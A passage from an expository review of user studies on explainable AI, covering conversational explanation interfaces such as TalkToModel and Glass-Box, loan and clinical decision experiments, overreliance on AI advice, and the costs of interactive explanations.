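People preferred the simplified text except on completeness, but they had no way to tell whether it was accurate. Serafim and colleagues left the effect of simplification on fidelity for later work, and they advise against using such a system in safety-critical settings.

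Language models were unreliable substitutes for the human raters. GPT-4o gave the simplified texts a higher average score for completeness than the full texts (4.1 against 3.4), but when asked directly which text was more complete, it chose the full one in 22 of 25 cases.

### Satisfaction, understanding and decisions

A loan officer may like an explanation without understanding the model, or understand the model without making better decisions. User studies often measure only one of these outcomes, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the others. The IXAII interviews and MAINLE ratings mostly concern satisfaction. In the earlier pilot study of LIMEtree, volunteers found LIME easier to use but answered more questions correctly with a tree.

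*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) examined whether data scientists could use explanation tools to find common problems in data and models. The researchers observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. The tools were SHAP and InterpretML's generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. Participants tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe the tools' charts. Better surrogates alone would not solve this problem, since an additive model is directly interpretable.

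#### Finding an answer

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular open-source dashboard. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training. Each person used each interface to answer five questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular prediction.

| Group and interface | Questions attempted | Correct among those attempted | Correct overall |
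|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers, dashboard | 75% | 66% | 49% |
| Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | 86% | 92% | 79% |
| Machine-learning group, dashboard | 74% | 63% | 46% |
| Machine-learning group, TalkToModel | 94% | 100% | 94% |

The median time per question fell from 159 seconds with the dashboard to 76 with conversation. This is good evidence that conversation helps people find information. Many of the dashboard errors were on two questions that required several steps, such as opening the right tab, selecting the patient and sorting the features.

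People's preferences did not closely match their performance. Only seven of the 13 people in the machine-learning group said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, even though none of them gave a wrong answer with it. One said they would rather look at the data themselves.

The software could look up or calculate the answer to every question. Nobody had to decide whether the model's prediction was right, as a doctor or loan officer eventually has to.

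#### Judging whether the model is right

In another experiment, 30 data-science practitioners checked a random forest's predictions of acute kidney injury for 12 hospital patients. Half of the predictions were wrong. The practitioners judged each prediction three times. They first saw one feature attribution, then also a curve showing how the prediction would change with the most important feature, and finally also Shapley values and a similar curve for another feature.

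The share of correct judgements rose from 52% to 66%, and the share of "definite" answers from 23% to 35%. Different explanations can therefore complement each other, although the experiment probably overstates the benefit. Everyone saw the explanations in the same order, so part of the gain may come from more time to think about the same patient. Experts had also helped select the patients by judging them with all the explanations available, which favoured the final stage. Of the 21 participants who commented on drawbacks, 15 mentioned the extra analysis and mental effort.

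The participants in that experiment also followed a fixed sequence. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested interfaces that people could explore. They recruited 306 people online, most without a background in machine learning, to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants made a first decision alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their minds. One group saw only the advice, and the other four could also consult explanations:

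- The dashboard group chose among five explanation methods.
- The button-chat group reached the same methods by choosing questions in a conversation.
- The guided-chat group had the same conversation, but the software directed them to the features behind their own first decision.
- The free-chat group typed questions to an agent that used GPT-4 to call the explainers and describe the results.

| Interface | Final accuracy | Switched to correct advice | Resisted wrong advice | Average time |
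|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Button chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Guided chat | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| Free chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

The two middle columns cover only cases where the participant initially disagreed with the AI system. Explanations made people more willing to accept the system's advice, but they also made people give up correct answers more often. These effects roughly cancelled out, and the differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant. The system was right 70% of the time, so someone who always copied it would have done better than the average member of any group.

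He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who have seen an explanation overestimate how well they understand the system. A simpler cause may also contribute. Every explanation in the experiment described how the AI system reached its advice, so participants who received wrong advice also received apparent reasons for it.

The free-chat result needs some caution because He and colleagues added this group after preregistering the rest of the experiment. The measure of resistance also depends on few cases, since the system was wrong about only three applicants in ten and a participant could resist only after judging that applicant correctly. Still, the gap between 29% with the dashboard and 11% with free chat was statistically significant.

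The paper's tests don't support the claim in its abstract that conversation improved understanding compared with the dashboard. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard, button chat and guided chat. On an objective measure, the free-chat group did significantly worse than the other three groups that received explanations. That measure compared the features behind participants' own decisions with SHAP's ranking, so someone who had good reasons to disagree with the model would have scored badly.

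Explanations don't always increase overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes a fact-checking experiment in which participants saw a claim, a model's verdict and its degree of certainty. Adding explanations did not make them overrely on the model. Participants often used the evidence to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. The loan participants had no similar evidence and could compare the AI system's reasons only with the application and their own judgement.

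*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes an experiment in which 63 surgeons and physicians received advice about ordering blood products before operations. Explanations in a format designed for clinicians produced higher acceptance, trust and usability scores than plain SHAP charts. Trust is still a poor measure of success, because higher acceptance benefits patients only when the advice is right.

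### Sokol and Flach's case for interaction

Sokol and Flach (2020) argue for interactive explanations in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, which shares its main title with the paper that introduced AI Explainability 360. They want users to be able to change the content of an explanation, not only how the software displays it. By this standard, the explanations in a dashboard with five tabs are static, even though users can interact with the dashboard.

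Sokol and Flach want users to be able to steer the explanation, mainly because a designer can't know in advance what each person already understands or wants to find out. They also point out that people normally explain things to each other in conversation, and that users' questions can help uncover unfair treatment or errors in the model.

They built a prototype called Glass-Box, which explains the credit decisions of a decision tree. Users could speak or type four kinds of question:

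| Question | What Glass-Box returns |
|---|---|
| Why? | The shortest change that would reverse the decision |
| Why, despite my age? | A change that doesn't involve age |
| Why, given my income? | A change that involves income |
| What if I were 27? | The model's decision for the altered applicant |

If a user asks whether the decision is fair, Glass-Box checks whether changing a protected attribute, such as sex, would reverse it.

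Sokol and Flach collected informal feedback from six experts at a conference and 11 visitors to a research festival. Many were satisfied with the explanations and said the personalised ones gave them information the default one had not. Some found the voice slow and switched to text. Others worried that they couldn't argue with the system or convince it that their case was more complicated. This feedback supports the idea that people want to steer explanations, but it doesn't show that steering helps them understand a model.

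The experiments support part of the argument. TalkToModel's users found answers faster and more accurately when they could ask for what they wanted. In the kidney-injury study, people judged predictions better after seeing several kinds of explanation, although they hadn't chosen which ones to see. The loan experiment came closest to testing personalisation, with a guided chat that adapted the conversation to each participant's reasons. The guided chat did not significantly improve trust or appropriate reliance on the advice compared with the ordinary button chat.

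Interaction seems most useful to people who already have a specific question, such as an applicant who wants to know whether paying off 5,000 would be enough to get the loan. It is less reliable for helping people notice that the model is wrong, because they may not know what to ask. An interface could help by showing evidence against the prediction without being asked, such as a similar past applicant whom the model would also have refused but who repaid the loan.

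Glass-Box also had an advantage over surrogate explainers because its explanations came directly from the decision tree that made the predictions. Two contradictory explanations therefore pointed to a fault in the model. With a surrogate, as Sokol and Flach note, the fault could lie in either the model or the explainer. Asking more questions then doesn't make it clearer which answers to believe.

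### What more control costs

Greater control takes more of the user's time. Participants in the loan experiment spent 22 minutes with advice alone and 62 minutes with free chat, but their accuracy was almost the same. Part of the extra time came from requiring chat users to view at least two kinds of explanation in each conversation. Sokol and Flach found that entering the 13 details of an imaginary applicant by voice put people off. They replaced this with ten ready-made applicants whom users could select by scanning a printed card, and later recommended a web form. A lender could reserve the full set of tools for disputed cases and auditors, and give most applicants one counterfactual and a form for testing changes.

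Letting users ask questions freely can also expose the model. An explanation such as "if you had been older than 25, you would have got the loan" reveals an exact threshold in Glass-Box's tree, and someone who asks enough questions can reconstruct the whole tree. Sokol and Flach suggest limiting the number of questions from untrusted users or replacing exact figures with phrases such as "slightly older". The vaguer wording protects the lender's model but doesn't tell applicants how much older they would need to be.

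Fluent answers are harder to check for a similar reason. "Your debts are too high" is easier to read than "debts over 10,000", but a user can test only the second by changing one number. An interface can show the rule and the actual values beside the sentence. It should also mark which statements come from a run of the black box and which come from the surrogate or a language model. In MAINLE's conversation about the flower, such a label would have warned the user that nobody had tested the answer.

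Finally, an interface that responds quickly has less time to query the model. Cutting LIME's sample from 5,000 copies to 500 makes an explanation up to ten times as fast but roughly triples the random error in the coefficients. In a conversation, an applicant might hear that debts mattered most and, two questions later, that income did, even though the application had not changed. The system can avoid this by saving and reusing the first explanation, but this hides the uncertainty, as a fixed random seed does.
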